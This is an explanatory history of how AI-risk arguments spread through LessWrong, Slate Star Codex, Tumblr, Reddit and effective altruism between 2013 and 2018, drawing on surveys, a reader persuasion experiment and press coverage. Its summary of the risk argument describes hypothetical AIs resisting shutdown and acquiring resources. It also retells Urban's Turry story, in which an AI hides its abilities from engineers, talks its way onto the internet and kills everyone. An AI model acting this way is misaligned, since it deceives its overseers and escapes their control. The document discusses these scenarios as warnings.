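# How AI-risk ideas spread from the rationalist diaspora into wider online culture, 2013–2018

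## The ideas and the places they moved to

AI risk here means the danger that an artificial intelligence more capable than humans escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Outside science fiction, few people discussed it before the early 2010s except for some academic philosophers and people at a handful of small institutes or on the mailing lists and blogs around them. The busiest public venue was LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its users called themselves rationalists. From about 2013 they scattered to personal blogs, Tumblr, Reddit and the effective altruism movement, which together became known as the rationalist diaspora. In the same years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking helped bring the subject to a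 mass audience. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much of the wider awareness came through the diaspora and how much through books, celebrities and the news.

### The argument as it stood around 2013

The argument usually began with how fast AI might improve. If an AI matched its designers' skill, it could build a better version of itself, which would be even better at designing AI. Yudkowsky thought this loop might take a machine from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best humans in almost every field, within days or months. Rationalists called such a jump a hard takeoff and worried that nobody would have time to correct a mistake.

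Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each redesign adds. Suppose the first makes the AI 10% more capable, the next adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Progress then levels off about 21% above the starting point. If each gain is larger than the last, progress speeds up until it hits a physical limit. Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in November and December 2008. Hanson expected AI to improve through many separate tools and pieces of knowledge spread across a whole economy, so that no single system would get far ahead. No system built by 2013 could settle the disagreement.

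A fast takeoff would be good news if the resulting machine wanted what people want, but *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that nobody should count on this. Its "orthogonality thesis" holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, and that skill does not supply the end. Some philosophers reply that a clever enough mind would recognise moral truths and act on them. Even if they are wrong, the thesis concerns only what is possible. The argument for danger also needs a premise that is easy to lose in a retelling, namely that human values are complicated and that a powerful machine whose goal leaves part of them out could do terrible damage.

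The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which both Yudkowsky and Bostrom were using by 2003. It is an AI whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It might start by running a factory well, but more metal, money, factories and computers would all help it make more paperclips, so it would never have enough. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, the example used paperclips because nobody was likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war.

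The paperclip story spread in at least two versions. The better-known one is about careless instructions: someone tells a machine to make paperclips and forgets to add limits. Yudkowsky has since said he intended a different version, in which people try to give the AI a sensible goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary from outside. More careful instructions would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

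The last part of the argument explains why many different goals would lead to the same trouble. Agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring money, materials and computing power, because these are useful for nearly everything. Bostrom called this the "instrumental convergence thesis", and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. A paperclip maximiser makes no more paperclips once someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even without malice or a survival instinct. Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review* (2019), compared this to the way humans destroyed woolly mammoths and moas in pursuit of other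 things. The reasoning is strongest for a system that plans over long periods towards a fixed goal, and it needs extra steps to apply to a program that answers a question and stops.

### LessWrong's rise, decline and relaunch

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. By then Yudkowsky had spent years on a mailing list about superintelligence and was frustrated with how people there reasoned. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required, partly to find and train researchers. In early 2009 he used his Overcoming Bias posts, known as the Sequences, to seed LessWrong. When the site opened, users were asked not to discuss human-level AI until the end of April 2009, so that the topic would not swamp a forum meant for rationality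 in general. People came to LessWrong for the reasoning and encountered the AI argument later, and this order recurred in several of the places they moved to.

LessWrong's activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at over 15,000 pageviews a day. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. Yudkowsky turned to fiction and to research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation he had helped found in 2000 to work on AI risk. Others moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and talked in person, or wanted blogs where they didn't have to ask whether a topic suited LessWrong. By 2015 the site's activity was a fraction of what it had been, according to a short history on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site.

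Vaniver (2015), in *LessWrong 2.0*, quoted a user called qsz, who had found that only seven people had received more than 100 points from other users' votes in the previous thirty days. Vaniver, who later led the effort to revive the site, compared it to a booster rocket that had done its job. In Vaniver's view, MIRI had its funding and as much publicity as it wanted, so Yudkowsky no longer had to write to attract supporters. Scott Alexander, another of the main writers who had left, wrote on Reddit that LessWrong got a reputation as an embarrassing place to post, good writers went elsewhere, and the newcomers who remained confirmed the reputation. Both accounts are participants' recollections. The two writers differ on causes but agree that the site had depended on a few writers and did not replace them.

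A team under the programmer Oliver Habryka rebuilt LessWrong with donated money, including $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The new site opened to the public on 20 September 2017, as Vaniver announced in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017). Long-standing users then voted on whether to adopt it, and 87% were in favour, according to *LW Migration Announcement* (2018). The old address began pointing to the new site in March 2018. Activity recovered after the relaunch, according to Bloom's *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019), but for most of 2013 to 2018 the conversation took place elsewhere.

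### Where the readers and writers went

The most important destination was Slate Star Codex (SSC), the blog that Alexander, a psychiatrist, began in February 2013. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationalist movement* ranks it first in the diaspora for engagement. Alexander could write there about politics, which LessWrong discouraged. In autumn 2013 he published "Scientific Freud", on the evidence for psychotherapy, and "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", a very long rebuttal of a far-right movement with an online following. He also published book reviews and essays on medicine and statistics.

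Alexander wrote about AI now and then. "Meditations on Moloch" (July 2014) is about how competition can destroy things that every competitor values. It discusses superintelligence only towards the end, as something that could complete the destruction or stop it. Two posts from May 2015 are more directly about AI. "AI Researchers on AI Risk" collects statements from people in the field who took the danger seriously, to answer the charge that only outsiders did. "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" argues for starting research long before superintelligent machines exist.

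Readers who came for the psychiatry therefore got the AI argument from a writer they already trusted. Vaniver suspected that the format also mattered, because a journalist could link to one man's blog much more safely than to LessWrong, which had an odd reputation. The critic Sheon Han (2024), in *Rat Traps*, attributes part of SSC's early success to its style. By 2019 Aaronson could list the psychologist Steven Pinker, the investor Paul Graham and the presidential candidate Andrew Yang among Alexander's followers. Alexander had reached a mainstream audience, though following him did not imply agreeing with him about AI. Still, Han, who began reading rationalist blogs in 2015, recalls that even well-read friends who were always online seemed not to know the blogs existed.

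Rationalist Tumblr was more of a running conversation. Users reply to a post by copying it to their own followers with the reply attached, so an exchange can reach people who follow neither of the people who began it. People mixed serious argument with personal news, fiction and many in-jokes, and one blog existed only to collect rationalists' remarks out of context. The community's older AI jokes suited this setting. LessWrong already had an account called Clippy, whose owner posted in character as a paperclip maximiser, and a Facebook page called Clippius Maximus carried memes and news commentary in the same voice. Jokes like these can make an idea familiar to people who have never seen the reasoning behind it. The best-known critic on Tumblr, a user called su3su2u1, attacked both MIRI and Yudkowsky's fiction. The user deleted the account in 2016, and gaps like this make Tumblr's role hard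 to reconstruct.

The rationalist community had its own subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the largest, r/slatestarcodex, to 26 February 2014. Its members discussed Alexander's blog, and its most notorious thread concerned the culture war. Aaronson's *De-sneering my life* explains that Alexander was never much more than a figurehead there. Another forum, r/RationalistDiaspora, was meant to gather links from the scattered blogs but saw little use. In August 2015 hostile readers got their own forum, r/SneerClub, which mocked rationalists but also kept their ideas in circulation.

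On general forums such as r/Futurology, someone could read a headline about Hawking's fears of AI without ever having heard of LessWrong. Reddit made r/Futurology a default forum in May 2014, so new accounts followed it automatically. Most people on r/slatestarcodex, by contrast, had presumably come from the blog. A surge of AI posts there would mainly show what the blog's existing readers were discussing. A surge on r/Futurology would show more about newcomers, but much less about whether rationalists had anything to do with it.

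*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is unusual here because it predates the diaspora and barely mentions AI. Yudkowsky published the novel online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. Its Harry, raised by an adoptive father who is a scientist, tests magic by experiment, catches his own errors of reasoning and refuses to accept that death is inevitable. Yudkowsky used "Less Wrong" as his pen name, and curious readers followed links in his Author's Notes to the site, where they could read the Sequences and the arguments about AI. The book may also have prepared people for those arguments by rewarding a character who follows a chain of reasoning to a strange conclusion and then acts on it, but that is much harder to show. There is some evidence that the novel led people to the cause. When MIRI asked nearly all of its donors who had given more than $3,000 in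 2013 how they first came across it, four named HPMOR. Because MIRI asked only donors, their answers cannot show what share of the novel's readers became interested in AI.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early organisations, founded between about 2007 and 2011, worked largely on global poverty and asked, for example, how many lives a given sum spent on malaria nets would save. Effective altruists favour large, neglected problems on which extra money or work can make progress. They also tend to multiply the size of a benefit by its probability. By this arithmetic, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 7,000 lives on average, counting only the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2013. If future generations count too, the figure becomes enormous. AI risk also looked neglected, because very few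 people worked on it at the time.

The obvious objection is that the one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Even a tiny guessed probability, multiplied by a large enough number, can make almost any project look worthwhile, while a malaria charity can cite trials. Effective altruists argued about this throughout the period. Still, AI risk was a legitimate candidate for funding for anyone who accepted the method, and EA had money to give. In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to the movement, granted MIRI $500,000.

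### Three meanings of "spread"

When an idea spreads, more people may hear of it, believe it, or act on it by giving money, changing jobs or pressing for new rules. These don't always happen together. Aaronson had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 and read the blogs for years without counting paperclip maximisers among humanity's urgent problems. He grew closer to the rationalists in the later 2010s, partly because of their support during an online row, Alexander's writing and the progress of machine learning. Yet in 2019 he still did not know whether there was a risk worth worrying about. The regulars of r/SneerClub had heard the argument many times and thought it ridiculous.

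People can also act on an idea without being fully convinced of it. Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about the technical research it had reviewed. Hearing about an idea is easier to count than believing it or acting on it, because researchers can use searches, page views and news stories. Acting often leaves dated records such as grants. Researchers usually have to ask people what they believe, and the answers depend a good deal on who chooses to reply.

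## Where readers came from and whether essays changed their minds

Nearly all the figures on how people reached the rationalists come from surveys that rationalists and effective altruists ran on themselves. These surveys suffer from self-selection bias, because people chose whether to join these groups and whether to respond. They miss, for example, anyone who read one SSC post about AI, found it silly and never came back. They are still useful for comparing the routes taken by people who stayed. Testing whether reading about AI risk changes anyone's mind requires an experiment, and Alexander ran one on SSC's readers in 2016.

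### How people found LessWrong

The biggest survey of the diaspora ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and had 3,083 respondents, according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). The previous survey, whose results came out in January 2015, had 1,503. ingres (2016), the user who organised the new survey, thought the doubling fitted a community that had moved elsewhere rather than shrunk. That is probably part of the explanation, but ingres had also opened the survey to the other blogs and forums, which brought in different people. About 54% read LessWrong without having registered an account, up from 35% in the previous survey, and 10% had never heard of the Sequences. Some of these people may have started on SSC or Tumblr and never been part of LessWrong.

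Of the 2,053 people who said how they had found LessWrong, 542 (26.4%) named HPMOR. The next most common answers were a link (13.4%), a friend (12.9%) and SSC (11.7%). Only 55 people (2.7%) named Reddit. HPMOR's lead over SSC is large, but the novel started three years earlier.

Referral answers also don't show how readers found the source that referred them. A LessWrong user who reanalysed the 2011 survey noticed that almost half of its respondents had come from Overcoming Bias or HPMOR, and that nobody had asked how they found those. The same user found that a third of the women had come through HPMOR, compared with 17% of the men, while men more often named Overcoming Bias and other blogs. So the novel seems to have reached some people whom the blogs were missing.

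None of this shows what the new arrivals came to think about AI. The closest ingres came to measuring their interest in the subject was asking what people wanted from a successor to LessWrong. Of the 1,459 who answered, 31% wanted less focus on AI, 13% wanted more and 56% wanted about the same. By comparison, 71% wanted more attention to outside sources. The answers suggest that most of these readers did not feel they were missing discussion of AI, but they do not measure belief, since a person can take the danger seriously and still be tired of reading about it.

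### Where they gathered

Respondents to the 2016 survey could also tick every community they were active in. The published percentages are too low because they are shares of 3,070 people (the full sample minus 13 responses that ingres filtered out), including 1,120 who skipped the question. The table shows the published percentages alongside percentages of the 1,950 people who answered.

| Community | Active members | Share of those who answered | Published share |
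| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 43% | 27% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 18% | 11% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 18% | 11% |
| r/rational | 274 | 14% | 9% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 13% | 8% |
| r/slatestarcodex | 244 | 13% | 8% |
| r/HPMOR | 230 | 12% | 7% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 11% | 7% |

Hacker News is a technology forum with no particular tie to the rationalists, and r/rational is a subreddit for fiction like HPMOR. Reddit was a minor route to LessWrong but a fairly important place for discussion, with three subreddits of more than 200 active members each. Some people were surely in more than one, so adding the three counts would overstate the total. HPMOR's subreddit still had 230 active members a year after the novel ended, which surprised ingres.

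SSC's lead was even greater among readers than among active members. About 64% of respondents called themselves regular readers of SSC, compared with 13% for LessWrong. Careless or joking answers probably did not distort this much, since ingres had planted a decoy community in the list and only four people claimed to belong to it. The larger worry is that a community whose users saw more links to the survey would look bigger than it was.

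### What SSC's readers thought about AI

Alexander also surveyed the blog's own readers. *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) reports 5,500 responses, and *SSC Survey Results 2019* (Alexander, 2019) reports 8,171. Some of the 2019 charts show 13,171 respondents, which Alexander attributed to a Google bug that sometimes adds 5,000 to a count. The rise from 5,500 to 8,171 is only a rough guide to how fast the readership grew, because it counts only the people who filled in the form.

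The 2017 form included a question about how concerned readers were about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. The first commenter on the results was surprised by how "middling" the answers were. In Alexander's experiment a few months earlier, participants' average concern was similarly between 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 (midpoint 5.5), even after some of them had read an essay on the subject. Most of these readers already knew the debate, and as a group they were moderately worried.

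SSC readers were also unusual. Alexander gave nearly the same survey to a hundred people from the US and UK who do small paid tasks online. The SSC readers reported an average score of 1,472 out of 1,600 on the SAT, the American college admission test, while the paid workers reported 1,272. SSC readers' opinions are therefore a poor guide to how other people would react to the same posts.

### Routes into effective altruism

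In the 2017 EA Survey, effective altruists reported how they had first heard of the movement. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford ranked the sources over all years. Personal contacts came first, LessWrong second and SSC fourth, just ahead of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. LessWrong was among the top three sources for people who joined in each year from 2009 to 2015, but fell out of the top five for those who joined in 2016. SSC had been rising since 2014. Both changes match the shift in activity from LessWrong to SSC.

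The ranking depends heavily on who shared the survey. SSC helped distribute it, so Mulcahy and colleagues warned that SSC readers might be over-represented. Someone from 80,000 Hours commented that the organisation had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. The commenter thought heavier promotion by 80,000 Hours could have more than doubled the number of responses and tilted them towards people who had found EA through the organisation.

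One way around this is to look at people who came together for some other reason. Mulcahy and colleagues picked out 406 respondents who belonged to the EA Facebook group and had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017. Their top answers were a personal contact (19%), "other" (17%), 80,000 Hours (10%), the book *Doing Good Better* (7%) and a TED talk (6%). Neither LessWrong nor SSC made the top five. A separate set of 100 answers, which the group's moderators collected from new members in late 2017, looked similar.

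Between 22 June and 22 July 2015, the moderators of an effective altruism (EA) Facebook group asked almost every new member where they had first heard of EA, and 216 of about 371 replied. About 12% named LessWrong, HPMOR, SSC, MIRI, Yudkowsky or the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that runs workshops on reasoning. The same share named the philosopher Peter Singer, and 28% named friends. LessWrong had been the top source in an earlier EA survey, probably in part because the site linked to the survey prominently. The Facebook figure for rationalist sources is a better guess for newcomers in 2015, though it rests on about 26 people and leaves out anyone who avoided Facebook. It may also miss some rationalist influence, since a friend who recommends EA could have learned about it on LessWrong.

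In the 2019 EA Survey, 2,137 people said where they had first heard of EA. LessWrong accounted for 9.6% of answers and SSC for 6.8%, together slightly more than the 14% for personal contacts. Among people who joined in 2018 and 2019, however, 80,000 Hours was the largest source at 17%. People who first heard of EA through SSC were less likely than average to be highly engaged, perhaps because most of them had joined recently.

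It is unclear how much of this concerns AI, because joining EA in these years could just as well mean giving to a malaria charity. Among the people who had come through SSC and commented on how it happened, the only post that several named was "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", which argues for giving a tenth of one's income to charity. The evidence is thin, since only 35 people left a comment and about six of them named that post, but it fits the pattern of people arriving for something else and meeting the AI argument later.

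The place where people first hear of a movement may also matter less than what they read afterwards. The 2019 survey let people tick everything that had been important in getting them involved, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did far better on this question than on the one about first hearing of EA. In a more relevant 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people working on, or interested in, problems affecting humanity's long-term future, including AI risk, what had been important in their path to that work. It asked this in several different ways, but the answers still rely on people's memory of events years earlier, and few people can say reliably which of a dozen blog posts changed their mind.

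### Alexander's experiment

An experiment doesn't rely on readers' memories, because the researcher assigns the reading and asks about it straight away. Alexander had been drafting a persuasive essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether any existing ones were better. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, posted on 22 September 2016, invited readers to read an essay explaining AI risk and then answer questions. Everyone was welcome, especially people who thought the subject was stupid.

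About half the participants rated their concern before reading anything. Alexander spared the rest because people who remember their first answer may adjust the second to suit it. The last digit of each person's birth date then decided which of five essays they read:

- 0 or 1: Tim Urban's "The AI Revolution", a popular piece from the blog Wait But Why
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own "Superintelligence FAQ"
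- 4 or 5: an essay by Lyle Cantor on Bostrom and the AI researcher Stuart Russell
- 6 or 7: an essay by Michael Cohen on extinction risk from AI
- 8 or 9: the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that we may not live in a computer simulation, which served as the control

Because a digit in someone's birth date has nothing to do with their opinion of AI, the five groups should have started with much the same views, and a large difference between them afterwards would have to come from the essays. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. About 70% said they had read all of it.

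Alexander had chosen the main measure in advance, which was the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. It rose by 0.5 points on average, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The differences between the four AI essays were small enough to be chance. Participants also rated the separate steps of the argument:

| Question (rated 1 to 10) | Before | After |
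| --- | --- | --- |
| Will we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Will it become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Will it become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Would a superintelligent AI turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Would a hostile superintelligence defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Readers were most doubtful about a takeoff within a year and human-level AI this century. Alexander found this fairly encouraging, since the case for worrying depends on neither. The essays stressed different steps in the argument, but none was clearly more persuasive than the others on the steps it stressed. Alexander wondered whether people who became more worried in general had raised all their answers.

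A month later, Alexander asked everyone to answer again, this time with nothing to read. Concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, so roughly two-thirds of the rise remained. The readers of all four AI essays were still significantly more concerned than the control group. The follow-up form initially had no option for birth dates ending in 8, a digit assigned to the control group. Alexander corrected this in *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* after the first commenter pointed it out, so it probably affected only the earliest replies.

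### How much of the change came from the essays

Some of the half-point change from before to after reading might have happened whatever people read, because answering several questions about a danger may be enough to make it seem more pressing. The control group, which read Carroll's essay, was included to account for this. The AI essays outperformed Carroll's by a statistically significant margin, but Alexander's write-up does not give the margin in points. It must have been less than one point, because all five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6.

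The estimated effect of the AI essays depends on how much the control readers' concern changed. Suppose the 0.5 is an average over all five groups, which were about the same size. If the control readers' concern did not change, the AI essays raised their readers' concern by about 0.6 points. If it rose by 0.3, the other readers' concern rose by 0.55, and the essays account for only 0.25 of that increase.

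Some evidence suggests that the control group's views did shift. A reader called PedroS tallied the data in a comment on Slate Star Codex. By this count, each of the AI essays persuaded between 62% and 64% of its readers, while Carroll's essay, which has nothing to do with AI risk, "persuaded" 50%. PedroS did not explain how the count worked, so it calls for some caution. If the count is right, the AI essays persuaded 12 to 14 percentage points more of their readers than the unrelated essay did.

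Even the gap between the groups may not be due entirely to persuasion. A commenter called suntzuanime said that readers could easily tell the control essay from the persuasive ones and might have raised their answers to be polite. Alexander replied that this seemed plausible, but that control readers kept writing in to say they did not see what their essay had to do with AI risk. He had also withheld the first set of questions from half the sample so that those people would have no earlier answer to raise, and the two halves turned out to change in the same way. Suntzuanime was not satisfied, suggesting that people might agree more readily with a claim because someone they liked was arguing for it, and asked whether the result would hold with a less popular host. Alexander hoped to repeat the questions after a year, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read.

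The comments support both sides. One control reader found the placebo "really obvious" and repeated their earlier answers as best they could remember them, but several others never suspected it was a placebo. Another participant admitted feeling obliged to show at least some increase, so as not to look closed to argument. This is the behaviour suntzuanime had in mind, and a control group would not correct for it, because readers of an essay unrelated to AI risk don't face that pressure.

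Carroll's essay was not perfectly neutral either. One reader took from it a new reason to doubt that people could ever simulate human-level intelligence. If many others did the same, the essay would have lowered the control group's concern and made the AI essays look more persuasive than they were. Another commenter suggested adding a third group that read nothing, which would have helped detect this effect.

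A commenter called Salem took the tie between the four essays as a sign that their specific arguments might not matter, and that any long text about AI risk would have brought the danger to mind. This is plausible, but the effect of a mere reminder should fade, and two-thirds of the effect remained at the follow-up a month later. The essays might also have tied because all four were competent, made much the same case, and were about equally good.

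A weakness of the follow-up is that many people did not return. Another commenter counted 3,627 participants in the first round and 2,347 in the second, a loss of about 35%, and asked whether dropout could explain the whole result. Alexander answered that the rise had happened within a single sitting, before anyone could drop out. Dropout therefore can't explain the first result, but it could still have affected the second. If the people who returned were those who had found their essay interesting, the effect would seem to last longer than it did.

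About 60% of participants already knew the AI risk debate at least fairly well, and only about 2% had never heard of it. Those who knew more were also more concerned, with a correlation of 0.47. As Alexander noted, people who think a subject matters are more likely to study it, so the correlation doesn't show that learning about AI risk makes people worry. The same self-selection affects all the surveys of LessWrong and SSC readers.

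The participants closest to newcomers were about 1,000 people who had "a little familiarity" with the subject. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander did not consider very different from the 0.5 for everyone, given the smaller sample. So there is no sign that the essays worked only on people who were already partly convinced. But even these 1,000 were SSC readers who had agreed to spend an evening on a long essay about AI, while most people who came across the idea in 2014 or 2015 got it from a headline.

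## Public attention before and after 2014

Many of those headlines followed a series of warnings from famous people between May 2014 and January 2015. These warnings were less independent of one another than they might have seemed to newspaper readers. Coverage of AI had also been growing for years before the warnings began.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

On 1 May 2014 Hawking published an opinion piece in The Independent, a British newspaper, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and they warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They described how such machines might repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1965. They also complained that few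 people did serious research on the danger outside non-profit institutes, and named four of these institutes, including MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States in early September. On 3 August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he said he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". The next day ABC News published *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014), which noted that Americans could not yet buy the book.

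Musk had already told CNBC in June that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. In late October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He also wanted governments to start regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

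The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation that Tegmark helped found, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among more than 70 early signatories, along with all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the main professional association for AI researchers. On 15 January, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

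The letter was much milder than Musk's remarks. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction or superintelligence. It eventually drew more than 8,000 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count, but someone who thought a hard takeoff was absurd could sign it, so the total does not measure belief in AI risk. The press still covered the letter widely. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, listed 13 outlets as a sample, including the BBC, CNBC and The Telegraph.

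Tim Urban's two-part essay for Wait But Why, which Alexander later used in his experiment, appeared on 22 and 27 January 2015. By the time the second part came out, the first had about 22,000 shares on social media. That suggests a large readership but doesn't measure it, because some people share articles without finishing them and others read without sharing.

In July 2017 Musk again warned about AI, calling it a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly disagreed. In August, while North Korea was threatening to fire missiles at Guam, Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk" than North Korea did (Segarra, 2017, *Elon Musk*).

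### How many people the book reached

*Superintelligence* sold very well for a dense philosophy book from a university press. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, it ranked 17th on the New York Times list of bestselling science books for August 2014, the month of Musk's tweet. *AI*, which the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of research, reports that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies and been translated into 31 languages by 2020, so some of those sales came after the period covered here.

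Oxford also wrote that the book had reached over 7 million people. This looks like the sum of two counts for Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, 4.8 million views on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. If so, the figure is a count of views of a short talk, including repeat views by the same person, and is weak evidence of how many people read the book. Oxford wrote the document to show that its research had mattered, which gave it a reason to prefer the larger number.

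### What Bostrom owed to LessWrong

*Superintelligence* drew on existing ideas. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), he did not intend the book as a deeply original work. His contribution was to apply the standards of analytic philosophy to a disorderly collection of ideas from the margins of academia. He and Yudkowsky had both been on the mailing list of the Extropians, a libertarian group who hoped that technology would end disease, ageing and even death. Bostrom had joined the list in 1996.

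Bostrom's book and LessWrong are best seen as products of an exchange of ideas between Bostrom and Yudkowsky that had lasted over fifteen years, so it would be wrong to call the book a respectable repackaging of Yudkowsky. In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued on the list for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied with an early form of the orthogonality thesis, that a machine could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally. He was ahead of Yudkowsky on this point, but he seems to have borrowed from Yudkowsky in the book's chapter on how fast an intelligence explosion might be, where several terms and arguments resemble those in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

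Readers at the time also connected them. MIRI ran an online reading group for the book, which it announced the week the book came out in the US. In *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a critic of both men, discussed the book together with a collection of Yudkowsky's essays.

The second part of Urban's essay, Wait But Why (2015), relies heavily on Bostrom, lists a MIRI paper among its sources and calls Yudkowsky's proposal for a safe AI goal the best attempt Urban had found. Its central story is about Turry, an AI that a small company builds to write notes in convincing handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, hides this from the engineers, persuades them to connect it briefly to the internet and eventually kills everyone, for the same reasons a paperclip maximiser would. Urban told the version of the paperclip story in which the AI is given careless instructions,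 so his readers missed the version Yudkowsky has said he intended.

Even news stories about Musk could introduce readers to ideas from LessWrong. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* explained Musk's August tweets by quoting Bostrom, two of his colleagues and Yudkowsky's line about atoms. The article ended with the forum's most embarrassing episode, Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it.

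### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses data that start well before 2014, which makes it possible to check whether the public conversation changed. The study drew on more than 3 million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016, and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed, including "loss of control", the fear that humans will lose control of powerful AI systems.

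The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. AI articles also became much more common, so the number mentioning loss of control grew even more than the share did. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the thirty years. Worries about jobs and hopes for AI in healthcare also rose sharply.

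The loss-of-control finding rests on only 231 mentions, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s must depend on a small number of articles. The labels were also generous, because one worker's vote was enough. Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, by checking the paragraphs themselves:

| Votes required | Labelled paragraphs that were correct | Correct paragraphs that the rule caught |
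| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

The last column makes the labels look more accurate than they are, because the researchers checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked. They accepted the errors because a stricter rule would have left too few examples to study. If the loss-of-control labels were about as accurate as the military ones, roughly one in five was wrong. Errors spread evenly over the years would not create a rise, but they would make results from a small sample less reliable.

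The category is also broader than AI risk as the rationalists understood it. The label Fast and Horvitz gave workers included two examples from films, Skynet from the *Terminator* series and *Ex Machina* (2015). A film review could therefore count, so some of the recent increase may come from writing about films.

They then tested whether the trend held outside the New York Times. Using the labelled paragraphs, they trained a program to recognise loss of control from a text's wording, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The share of posts it flagged rose in much the same way as in the newspaper. In a check of 100 posts, about 80% of its flags were correct. Reddit users were often discussing the news, so the two trends are not fully independent. The mix of users also changed, for example once r/Futurology became a default forum. Still,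 the result makes it unlikely that the rise only reflected the preferences of the newspaper's editors.

### The forum did not share in the publicity

The publicity of 2014 does not seem to have sent large numbers of people to LessWrong. The site's traffic began a general decline in early 2012, which continued through the publication of Bostrom's book, Musk's tweets and the open letter. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* gives Google's figures for nearly the whole life of the old site, which had 52.2 million page views in 19.7 million visits. The only upswing noted came when users began trying to revive the site in late November 2016, and it was small compared with the earlier losses.

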